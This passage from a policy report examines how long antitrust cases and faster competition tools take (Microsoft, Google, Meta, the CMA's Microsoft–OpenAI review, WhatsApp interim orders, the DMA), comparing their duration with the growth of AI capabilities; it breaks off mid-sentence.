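Congress once tried to speed up such cases with the Expediting Act of 1903, which sent appeals in the government's civil antitrust cases straight from the trial court to the Supreme Court. The justices then had to hear routine cases along with important ones, and they complained about working through enormous trial records that no appeals court had reviewed first. The Act also left the parties without an ordinary way to appeal an interim order before the final judgment.

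Congress limited direct appeals to the Supreme Court in 1974, in the same statute that contains the Tunney Act. Appeals now go to the ordinary appeals courts unless the trial judge certifies that immediate Supreme Court review is important to the public, and even then the Supreme Court can decline. It heard the challenge to the AT&T settlement directly and affirmed the settlement on 28 February 1983, six months after Greene entered it.

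Jackson certified the Microsoft appeal for direct Supreme Court review too, although the D.C. Circuit had already arranged to hear it with all its available judges. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in September 2000, so the attempt delayed the appeal by about three months. Direct review would have saved perhaps half a year. Automatic direct appeal would not have shortened the IBM case, which never reached a judgment.

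### Posner's argument

Jackson's mediator was Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the best-known antitrust scholars. In *Antitrust in the New Economy* (2001), he argued that antitrust law could handle software, internet businesses and the communications industry that supported them, but that enforcers and courts were too slow and lacked the technical expertise. He wrote that federal courts are efficient by the standards of the American legal system, but that lawyers run the cases, judges have no technical training, and due process limits how much a case can be shortened.

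Posner saw two kinds of harm in long cases. A case may last so long that its result no longer matters. His example was the aluminium producer Alcoa, which had lost its monopoly for unrelated reasons before the government's case against it ended. A pending case also makes investment riskier and planning harder for everyone it might affect. One government suit tends to attract others, from the states, the European Union and private plaintiffs, and these prolong the original dispute. In 1982 IBM's lawyer likewise blamed the government's case for many private ones.

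The article also explains why a company might take advantage of the delay. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so nearly all the revenue from a software monopoly is profit. Extending the monopoly by a year or two can therefore be worth more than the exclusionary tactics cost.

Posner admitted that he had no complete solution. He wanted agencies to hire technical staff, and judges to appoint a neutral expert chosen by the experts on each side. He also proposed ending most antitrust suits by states and replacing separate private cases with Justice Department suits for damages on behalf of all victims. He rejected a specialist technical court because its judges' knowledge would be out of date before they were appointed. These changes might have shortened the Microsoft case by months, but probably not to less than a year.

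Sullivan (2001), in *Is Competition Policy Possible in High Tech Markets*, accepted that antitrust cases were slow but argued that enforcement was still worthwhile. He thought Posner was wrong to judge antitrust only by whether each remedy repaired its market, because cases also teach companies what the law forbids. He pointed out that the courts had managed the Microsoft case far better than IBM's. The FTC had moved faster still against Intel, which it accused of withholding technical information from customers to make them give up patent claims. Intel agreed to a consent order in August 1999, 14 months after the complaint, but the order required only a limited change of conduct. Sullivan's evidence is encouraging because it shows that enforcement can take about a year when the company is willing to settle, but it leaves out contested cases, which matter most for AI.

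### Does being sued restrain a company?

Some scholars, including the law professor Tim Wu, argue that most of the benefits of the IBM and Microsoft cases came before any ruling or did not depend on one. A company that expects a judge to read its emails may avoid attacking new rivals. If so, an antitrust case can change a company's behaviour soon after the investigation starts, and the length of the trial matters much less.

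IBM provides the best evidence that a company can change its conduct while a case is pending. In June 1969, five months after the complaint, it announced that it would charge separately for software and services, so independent software companies no longer had to compete with a product that appeared to be free. In 1981 IBM bought the operating system for its first personal computer from Microsoft, then a small company, and left Microsoft free to sell the system to other manufacturers. Compatible PCs and a large software industry followed. Some time after May 1973, IBM also gave all its employees a new edition of its booklet on business conduct, which had a chapter on antitrust theory. In October 1981, when it probably expected to win, IBM reorganised to sell more aggressively, which suggests that it had been holding back.

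Each of these facts has another explanation. IBM said in December 1968, before the government sued, that it would change its pricing, so the investigation may have influenced that decision but the lawsuit cannot have. The PC team wanted to launch within about a year, and buying parts from outside was the fastest way to do that. The booklet reprinted a 1956 consent decree, which IBM had to obey whether or not the government sued again. The Justice Department's 1995 memorandum also suggests that the case came to cover IBM's conduct up to 1975, so the government's lawyers evidently did not think the lawsuit had stopped that conduct.

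Restraint could also harm customers. Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, argue that the suit raised IBM's computer prices. A company that avoids price cuts for fear of looking predatory leaves more room for competitors, but its customers pay more. Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Basics* makes a related objection from a free-market position, suggesting that IBM might have used the time and money it spent on its defence to invent things. Nobody can observe those inventions or the competitors that IBM might have crushed without the suit.

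For Microsoft, the argument centres on Google, which started in 1998, the year of the complaint, and later became an antitrust defendant itself. By the early 2000s most people reached Google through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or made Google's work badly, but it did not do so on a scale that stopped Google growing. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted Microsoft, and that as a result it lost the market for phone operating systems to Google's Android. He had an obvious interest in blaming the government, and he was describing distraction rather than caution. The effect of the pending suit is also hard to isolate, because Google had a better search engine and the settlement was in force from 2002.

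Microsoft's conduct while under antitrust scrutiny is the strongest evidence that such scrutiny does not generally restrain companies. It began its campaign against Netscape in about 1995, after four years of federal investigation and about when it was settling the first case. In 1999, during the trial, it tied its media player to Windows, and the European Commission later fined it for doing so. Sullivan noted in 2001 that Microsoft was preparing to build more functions into the next version of Windows. Pending litigation seems to have made Microsoft and IBM more careful about some practices, but it did not stop Microsoft from fighting a rival it thought threatened its main product.

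## The Google and Meta cases, 2020 to 2026

The US government brought its next big monopoly cases against technology companies in late 2020, more than two decades after it sued Microsoft. The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in October, and seven weeks later the FTC sued Meta, then called Facebook. In January 2023 the department sued Google again, over the technology that places advertisements on websites. Judges found Google liable in both of its cases, Meta won its case, and no judge ordered a breakup.

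In the two older cases, the market changed before the judges ruled. OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after the Google search complaint. TikTok barely figured in the early arguments about Meta, but it was Meta's strongest competitor by the time of the trial.

| Stage | Google search | Google advertising | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 20 October 2020 | 24 January 2023 | 9 December 2020 |
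| Start of trial | 12 September 2023 | 9 September 2024 | 14 April 2025 |
| Ruling on liability | Against Google, 5 August 2024 | Against Google, 17 April 2025 | For Meta, 18 November 2025 |
| Ruling on remedies | 2 September 2025 | Unsealed September 2026 | None |
| Complaint to last ruling shown | 4 years 10 months | About 3 years 8 months | 4 years 11 months |

### The search case

Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers to make its search engine the default on their products. The payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. The Justice Department argued that the contracts kept rival search engines from reaching users and getting the queries they needed to improve their results. Judge Amit Mehta agreed, finding that Google's share of general searches in the United States had risen from 80 per cent in 2009 to 89 per cent in 2020, and that the contracts had helped freeze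 the market for more than a decade.

Mehta recounted the case's history in his main remedies opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), for the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Pretrial work took almost three years, during which he threw out several claims, including some about Android and voice assistants. The trial lasted two months, and he took nearly nine more to write the liability ruling. Deciding on remedies took another 13 months, including six months for gathering evidence and a three-week hearing. The parties then disagreed about the wording of the order, so he did not enter the final judgment until 5 December 2025, more than five years after the complaint.

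An appeals court overturned the Microsoft breakup order partly because the trial judge had not held an evidentiary hearing on remedies. Mehta held one, which should make his order harder to overturn on that ground, but the hearing and the preparation for it added most of a year to the case.

At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon of the best AI models doubled about nine times between the complaint and the remedies ruling, a roughly 500-fold increase.

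### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ten months before the search trial began, but it hardly affected the liability ruling. No witness testified that chatbots were a near-term threat to search engines. Mehta found in August 2024 that AI might transform search but had not replaced the traditional ingredients of a search engine. Language models had reduced the need for data on what users search for and click, but he saw no evidence that they could do without that data. Google's advantage in the data therefore still counted against the company.

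The evidence had changed by the remedies hearing in April 2025, where the first witness presented generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) as an emerging competitor to search. Google estimated that people sent ChatGPT 1.2 billion queries a day, compared with 140 million for its own Gemini app. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive who testified for Google, said that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years and that chatbots were probably the reason. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case" and that he was being asked to predict the future, which he called "not exactly a judge's forte".

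The change helped Google most on payments. The Justice Department wanted to ban nearly all of Google's payments for search distribution. Mehta accepted that a ban could open the market, but he refused it for two main reasons. First, it might harm the companies that receive the money. Mozilla, for example, feared that losing it could put its Firefox browser out of business. Second, many distributors might keep Google as the default for free because their customers prefer it, which would save Google billions.

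Mehta also gave a reason for not banning the payments that he could not have given when the trial ended in 2023. At that time, Microsoft's chief executive had testified that investors regarded internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". By 2025, companies and investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that could compete with Google. Mehta hoped that Google would not simply outbid these rivals for distribution if they built better products, and he called continued payments "more palatable now". Because of the time that had passed, Google had an extra argument for continuing the practice at the centre of the case. Mehta said he would reconsider a ban if competition failed to recover.

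AI had much less to do with Mehta's refusal to order Google to sell its Chrome browser. About 20 per cent of US searches go through Chrome's default setting, and the government's economist estimated that a sale would move only 7 per cent of the market to rivals. Mehta found that Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restrictions, and that its monopoly rested partly on lawful conduct. The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail. The case covered only the US market, but more than 80 per cent of Chrome's users live outside the United States. The browser also depends heavily on Google's engineers and infrastructure.

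Berin, Suzor and Cerione, in *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?*, write that the rise of generative AI spared Google harsh penalties. That is partly true of the decision on payments, but Mehta's stated reasons for his decision on Chrome would have applied equally without chatbots. Lima-Strong (2025), in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*, points out that there was little sign in October 2020 that AI would become one of the biggest factors in the case. Neither side could have planned for it, so it is hard to blame the government for building its case around older search engines.

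### The order and how it reaches AI

The judgment lasts six years. Google may no longer make exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It cannot require a phone maker to install one of these products in return for a Play Store licence. It also cannot stop a partner from offering a rival chatbot. Google can still pay for default placement, but no deal may tie a partner to it for more than a year.

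Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search data, including parts of its web index and records of how users interact with results. The user data should help most with rare queries, which Google sees far more often than anyone else. Competitors may also buy search results and search advertisements from Google, largely on ordinary commercial terms, while they build their own systems. Mehta set up a technical committee to help the government enforce these requirements.

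Google objected to any remedy that covered AI products, because those products were outside the markets the government had sued over. Mehta relied on a Microsoft ruling about remedies for the states that had refused to settle, which extended the remedy to server software that posed a new threat to Windows. He asked whether the new technology could do a similar job to the old one and had a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly, and found that chatbots met both conditions. For anyone worried about slow courts, this is one of the more encouraging parts of the case, because this test lets a judge apply an old liability ruling to a new technology without another trial on liability.

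The extension is limited, however. In a second opinion, *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), which accompanied the final judgment, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a government definition of AI products so broad that it would have covered features in Gmail and Google Photos. The judgment applies only to AI products for which answering questions on a wide range of topics is a principal function. An internal system that speeds up Google's AI research would probably fall outside it, even if that system mattered far more to the balance of power than a chatbot.

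Mehta also agreed with Google that competitors should have to prove every year that they still qualify. He said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo would have no difficulty doing so. OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had about 85 per cent of chatbot use in the United States in December 2024. A remedy for Google's dominance in search is therefore likely to benefit, among others, the company that led the next market, chatbots.

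### Compliance and the appeals

Google changed some of its conduct before Mehta ruled on remedies. It rewrote its revenue-sharing contracts so that partners could choose search products separately for each device. Its February 2025 agreement with Motorola specified that AI apps did not count as rival search services. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, Google told three Android partners that it would no longer enforce terms limiting their freedom to install and promote other companies' AI assistants. Mehta credited the case with these changes. They came after the liability ruling, more than four years after the complaint, so they are better evidence that losing a case restrains a company than that being sued does.

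The technical committee's provisions applied at once, and the rest of the judgment was due to take effect in early February 2026, 60 days after Mehta entered it, unless a court postponed any part. The two sides still disagree about what the order requires. The Law360 article *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the trial court that the Justice Department and the states are demanding unreasonable measures that go beyond what the judge intended. The judgment's six-year term would lose much of its value if the parties spent a good part of it arguing about the first steps.

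Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the D.C. Circuit to uphold the liability ruling but reverse the decision to let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google argued in October that it had competed on the merits and that doing so can never break antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

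The two sides agreed that the appeal was urgent and jointly asked the court to hear argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court does not appear to have announced a date by 5 December. Even if it accepted that date, the argument would come a year after the final judgment. In the Microsoft case, the same court took about a year after the breakup order to issue its full decision.

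The appeal judges will also work from old evidence, because the remedies hearing ended in May 2025, 19 months before the earliest possible argument. If METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months held throughout that period, the time horizon of the best models would grow almost fortyfold. By the time the judges rule, it may already be clear whether Mehta was right to hope that Google would not simply outbid the AI companies.

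### Google's advertising business

The advertising case moved faster. The Justice Department and eight states sued in January 2023 in a Virginia federal court known for quick schedules. Judge Leonie Brinkema began the trial less than 20 months later. In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for the software that website publishers use to sell advertising space and for the exchanges that auction that space automatically. She heard evidence on remedies that September.

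Her remedies ruling, unsealed in September 2026, ordered Google to open up its advertising technology to competitors but refused the government's request for a breakup. The Justice Department welcomed the order but left open an appeal over the breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Although the court has a reputation for speed and the government largely won, the case took more than three and a half years to reach a remedy, including 17 months after the liability ruling.

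Other companies harmed by the same conduct can rely on a liability ruling when they sue for damages. Google has tried to pause one such trial in New York, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The publishers suing Google say its appeal in the government's case is no reason to wait.

The Justice Department and the FTC have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. For concentrated AI power, these failures may be more worrying than how long the cases take, because even a fast court might choose a milder remedy, which usually takes longer to change a market.

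### FTC v. Meta

Facebook bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC reviewed both deals and let them go ahead. In December 2020 it sued Facebook, arguing that the company had bought them to remove threats to its monopoly of "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. The FTC counted Snapchat and a small network called MeWe as competitors of Facebook and Instagram, but not TikTok or YouTube.

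Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because the FTC had not given enough support for its claim that Facebook had a monopoly. The agency filed a more detailed version, and in January 2022 he let the main claim proceed. Gathering evidence took most of the next three years. In November 2024 he allowed the case to go to trial but warned that the FTC faced hard questions. The trial lasted more than six weeks in the spring of 2025.

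In November 2025, Boasberg ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. He described how much the apps had changed. Americans were spending only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos that an AI system had picked from accounts they did not follow, which is also how TikTok works. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. Boasberg noted that his 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether to dismiss the case had not mentioned TikTok.

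With TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta had about 30 per cent of the time users spent, far too little for a monopoly. Boasberg thought including YouTube was more debatable than including TikTok, so he repeated the calculation without YouTube. Meta's share was then 54 per cent by the FTC expert's figures, still below the level at which courts usually find a monopoly, and it seemed to be falling. He decided the case on this point alone, so he never ruled on whether Facebook had bought Instagram and WhatsApp to avoid competing with them.

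### Why delay helped Meta

The result depended on the date as of which the FTC had to prove Meta's monopoly. The FTC sued under a provision of the FTC Act that lets it ask a court for an order when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took the present tense literally, so the FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in 2025, regardless of its power in 2012 or 2020. The law firm Steptoe's *Musings on Meta* calls this choice of date critical to the decision.

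If a court judges market power at the time of trial, a longer case gives the market more time to change, and the government could lose even if the company was a monopoly in the past. Suppose that a monopoly has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its dominance to a new product. It then has a 59 per cent chance of staying dominant through a five-year case, and a 25 per cent chance of staying dominant for the 13 years between the Instagram purchase and the trial. If faster technological change raised the yearly risk to 30 per cent, the chance of staying dominant through the five-year case would fall to 17 per cent.

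A defendant can also contribute to changes in the market. Meta added short videos from strangers to its apps, which made them more like TikTok and made the FTC's claim of a separate market look weaker. Meta presumably did this to keep its users, regardless of the case. But a company that knows the court will examine the market as it stands at trial has good reason not to hurry the case.

The FTC argued in its post-trial brief that if Meta broke the law by buying Instagram and the purchase still weakened competition in 2025, a court could order a remedy for the lingering harm. It also said that sharing with friends remained a distinct service, in which Meta faced much weaker competition than it did in video. Boasberg accepted that connecting with friends was still an important part of Facebook and Instagram, but he found that it had become a small part of what people did there. He wrote that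 a rule allowing remedies for lingering harm might be sensible, but that Congress had not passed one.

An order against a company that no longer has market power could impose heavy costs and restore little competition. But Boasberg's rule lets a company buy its most promising rival, profit from the purchase for years, and then escape a remedy and keep the profits because a different rival has appeared. This risk is greatest in fast-changing markets, where the purchased rival might have been the company that brought about the change.

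The rule can also hurt the defendant. If a company's power grows during the case, the evidence against it will be stronger at trial than when the complaint was filed. A company that pulled far ahead of its rivals by automating AI research might find it very hard to argue in court that it faced healthy competition, but the ruling might come only after its lead was settled. Boasberg based the rule on the FTC Act, so it does not directly govern the Justice Department's monopoly cases, which the department brings under the Sherman Act. But he also cited the Supreme Court's 1920 US Steel decision, which looked at what the company had the power to do at the time of the decision. That case was brought under a statute other than the FTC Act.

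The FTC might have lost even with a quicker trial. One estimate put Meta's share of users' time at 58 per cent in 2022 in a market that included TikTok but not YouTube, which is also below the usual level for a monopoly. The agency would have had to persuade Boasberg to exclude TikTok, which might have been easier before the apps converged. Most of the delay came before the case began. Both purchases were public and the FTC had reviewed them, so there was almost no delay in detecting them, but it waited more than eight years after the Instagram deal to sue.

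The FTC has appealed. In August 2026, Meta told the D.C. Circuit that friends' posts were less than 15 per cent of Facebook's news feed and 5 per cent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October, the FTC again urged the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other outside groups back Meta and dispute, among other things, the FTC's account of the law that allows it to sue (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*), so the question of timing evidently remains open. If the FTC wins, the case would probably return to the trial court more than six years after it started.

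### Did the law come too late, or did competition solve the problem first?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, takes the second view. Its *Antitrust Needs to Catch Up with the Pace of Technology* (2025) argues that enforcers treat markets as static while new technology disrupts the leaders before a lawsuit can finish. People increasingly look for answers on AI platforms, and by September 2025 Google's share of general information searches had fallen by 8 per cent that year. Meta's share of digital advertising had dropped by about 10 per cent since 2021. AEI also objects to the data sharing in the search case because it makes copying Google cheaper and so weakens the incentive to build something better.

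The evidence in the Google case only partly supports this. Mehta found in September 2025 that Google was still dominant in search and that no existing rival had taken market share from it. Microsoft had added AI to its Bing search engine, but no new distributor had made Bing its default. Neeva, a start-up that built its search engine on AI, had already left the market because it could not get enough distribution. AEI counts the AI summaries at the top of search results as evidence that AI is displacing search, but many of those summaries are Google's own, and Google's US queries rose by 1.5 to 2 per cent after it introduced them. Chatbots had become serious competitors to Google for some kinds of question but had not ended its monopoly.

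Those who think the law came too late point out that Google can still pay for default placement. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes state enforcers as telling the D.C. Circuit that if these payments continue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". After the Meta ruling, Senator Amy Klobuchar said that antitrust law was not keeping up, and the chairs of a Democratic group in the House called the decision "wrong and dangerous", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*. Congress could change the FTC Act so that past violations with continuing effects are enough to support a case. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) discusses what legislators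 might consider after the ruling.

Competition explains what happened to Meta better than what happened to Google. Meta's share of users' time fell as TikTok grew, while Google's search business remained dominant for the whole case. But TikTok's success does not show that the Instagram purchase was harmless. TikTok reached the United States six years after the purchase, and nobody knows what an independent Instagram would have become in the meantime.

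In both cases, a company outside the incumbent's control weakened its dominance by making better use of a new technology. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to turn it into a hugely popular chatbot. Rivals can overtake a leader this way only if they have access to good enough models, researchers and chips. If one company's AI were doing most of the world's best AI research, that company would probably also develop the next disruptive technology, and a court could not count on a newcomer to make up for a slow case.

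## Faster competition tools: the Microsoft–OpenAI review and the WhatsApp chatbot orders

Competition authorities have quicker tools than a monopoly suit. They can review a merger, issue an interim order while they investigate, or enforce rules that already bind the largest companies. Authorities in London, Rome and Brussels have used the first two on AI companies. Italy issued an interim order 68 days after the conduct it objected to. A British review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took 15 months and ended without assessing whether the partnership harmed competition.

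### The Microsoft–OpenAI review

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by late 2024. On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced his return. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) suspected that Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased, and on 8 December it invited comments on whether there was a merger to review.

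UK merger law recognises three levels of control over a company: material influence over its policy, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger. The CMA normally has four months to act after a merger takes place or its important facts become public. Microsoft had reached the first level of control over OpenAI in 2019, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since reached the second level.

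According to the CMA's final decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), its merger staff saw no reason to investigate the partnership in 2019, because the AI industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Microsoft sent them a briefing note in February 2023, when it was investing another $10 billion. They again declined to investigate, because they thought Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not changed.

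The review was slow partly because no clear line separates influence from control. Staff had to read internal documents to learn how the two companies actually dealt with each other. The companies' accounts also changed. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs. Microsoft acknowledged during the review that it had had material influence since 2019.

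Meanwhile, the partnership kept changing. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 and gave it up the following July. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 from investors that included SoftBank and Nvidia. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, Microsoft agreed to loosen its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, but OpenAI could now build some capacity with other partners.

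On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and therefore that it had no power to review the partnership. It gave particular weight to recent changes in OpenAI's computing supply. Microsoft was still the exclusive supplier in 2024, so an earlier decision might have gone the other way. But the CMA also concluded that Microsoft had influenced Altman's return without driving it, so a quick review could easily have ended the same way. As in the Meta case, the authority judged the company's power on the day of the decision, and the facts had changed during the delay.

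The CMA's 40-working-day limit for the first phase of a merger inquiry did not speed up the review, because the period begins only when the CMA formally opens an inquiry. Its case page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), shows that it did so on 4 March 2025, the day before it announced the result. Critics suspected that government pressure on regulators to promote economic growth had influenced the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

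The time horizon of the best AI models grew about elevenfold while the CMA decided whether it had the power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, based on METR's estimate that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023.

### The WhatsApp orders

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has an interface that lets businesses connect their systems to the app. Chatbot makers used it too, including OpenAI and the makers of Luzia, a Spanish assistant, and Poke, an assistant from a Californian start-up. In March 2025 Meta began adding its own assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe. That October it banned all other general-purpose assistants from the interface, though ordinary businesses could still use AI to answer their customers.

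| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 July 2025 | Italy opens an investigation into the installation of Meta AI in WhatsApp |
| 15 October 2025 | Meta bans rival assistants, with immediate effect for newcomers |
| 25 November 2025 | Italy adds the ban to its case and starts proceedings for an interim order |
| 4 December 2025 | European Commission opens its own investigation, leaving out Italy |
| 22 December 2025 | Italy orders Meta to suspend the ban, and announces this two days later |
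| 15 January 2026 | Ban takes effect for assistants already on WhatsApp |
| 9 February 2026 | Commission sends Meta a statement of objections proposing an interim order |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rivals for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | Commission objects to the fee and extends its case to Italy |
| 5 May 2026 | Commission holds a hearing |
| 9 June 2026 | Commission orders Meta to restore free access |
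| August 2026 | Meta appeals to the EU's General Court |
| 20 October 2026 | Commission publishes the full text of its order |

EU and Italian law set almost the same test for an interim order. The authority must find, on a first look at the evidence, that the company has probably broken competition law. It must also show urgency, meaning that waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm to competition. It can therefore act without first proving the whole case, which takes most of the time in an ordinary investigation.

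On the first point, the order by the Italian Competition Authority (2025) relied mainly on WhatsApp's reach. More than 80 per cent of Italians use it, and Meta had over 60 per cent of the market for messaging apps. The ban looked like an abuse of this dominant position because Meta had closed a platform it had previously opened to everyone. On urgency, the authority pointed to newcomers such as Luzia and Poke, which had no large platform of their own for reaching users. More than half of all prompts to Meta AI came through WhatsApp, so the channel was valuable to Meta too.

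Italy issued the order just 27 days after opening the interim proceedings. It could move quickly because it already had a case open against Meta and had questioned both OpenAI and Meta within a week of the ban. Meta still had time to file a written defence on 5 December and appear at a hearing on 16 December.

The European Commission took just over six months from opening its investigation to ordering interim measures against Meta. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* says the Commission lags behind several national authorities in using such measures, largely because lawyers think the EU test is hard to meet. The Meta order was only the second under the current EU regulation, which dates from 2002, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

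Meta's fee also accounts for some of the delay. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's head of competition policy, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain, so access remained blocked in practice. The Commission had to send Meta a second set of objections, and the order came 14 weeks after the fee. Any company under investigation can try replacing the practice the authority objected to with a slightly different one that has much the same effect, so that the authority has to start part of its work again.

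The European Commission gave Meta five working days to comply with the order (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta replied that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid service for free at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). In the full text of the order, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

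The cases were still open at the start of December 2026. Slaughter and May, the law firm acting for Meta, says the company filed its appeal in August. An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission order, but the court can suspend one if the company asks. The court suspended a 2001 Commission order against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, within months, according to Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*. The Commission has no deadline for its main investigation. The Italian authority had planned to complete its own by 31 December 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italy opens antitrust probe into Meta over WhatsApp AI chatbot exclusion* (2025).

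Even the slower of the two orders came less than eight months after the ban, while the Google search case took almost five years to go from complaint to remedies ruling. At METR's current doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow more than fourfold in eight months. Interim orders are therefore among the few competition tools that can work within a year or so.

But the WhatsApp case was unusually easy to handle quickly. Meta published the new terms and gave existing chatbots three months' notice, so the change was detected almost immediately. Chatbot makers had an immediate reason to complain, and the remedy was simply for Meta to go back to its old terms. If a company pulled ahead by automating its own research, there might be no public act to complain about and no earlier arrangement to restore.

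### Rules fixed in advance: the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes one of the slowest parts of an antitrust case, proving that a company dominates a properly defined market. The Commission instead designates the largest platform companies as "gatekeepers", mostly by size. It presumes that a company qualifies if, broadly, it has annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Gatekeepers must follow a fixed list of duties and prohibitions, and the Commission does not have to show that a breach harmed competition.

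The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, designated the first six gatekeepers in September 2023 and could enforce their duties from March 2024, more than three years after the proposal. It opened its first investigations later that month and issued its first two non-compliance decisions on 23 April 2025. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their personal data for advertising.

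Each of those decisions took 13 months from the opening of the investigation, one month over the Commission's legal target. That is much faster than a monopoly suit, but still not fast. The gap is smaller if the time spent on legislation is counted. The first fines came four years and four months after the DMA was proposed, only six months less than Google's search case took to reach a remedies ruling. Legislators do this work only once, though, so the Commission can deal with the next breach without starting over.

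Under the law, as with merger notification, a slow decision can harm the company rather than the public. Meta challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for Facebook Marketplace, its classified advertising service, and the General Court annulled that part of the decision in June 2026 (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026). The Commission had withdrawn the designation in April 2025, but by then Meta had been subject for more than a year to duties that should not have applied. Placing this burden on companies is unfair when the Commission is wrong, but it gives them less reason to drag out a dispute.

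WhatsApp has been designated under the DMA since September 2023, yet the Commission used ordinary antitrust law against the chatbot ban. Steptoe attributes this to the DMA's fixed list of obligations, which legislators wrote before ChatGPT existed, with the disputes of the 2010s in mind. The list requires large messaging services to work with smaller ones, for example, but contains no clear duty to admit AI assistants to an interface for businesses. The Commission can update some duties and investigate new practices, but that also takes time.

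The DMA's thresholds are a bigger problem for limiting concentrated AI power because they count users, and a model that a company uses only for its own research has no outside users. A developer could gain a decisive lead without its most important system ever coming under the DMA.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

All these tools assume that some company has, or might gain, market power that lasts long enough for an authority to act. Scholars disagree about whether that is true of AI.

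A *natural monopoly* is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two or more could. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that much of the AI industry tends towards natural monopoly. They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing up to models and applications, and find that a few companies control several of them. They favour supplementing antitrust suits with the tools governments have long used on railways and utilities, such as making a company serve all customers on equal terms, barring it from competing with its own customers, and creating a public alternative. Other scholars dispute the natural-monopoly view, including in 2026 replies in the Minnesota Law Review.

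Much depends on the cost of serving each user. If a company spends F on training a model and c on serving each of its q users, its average cost per user is

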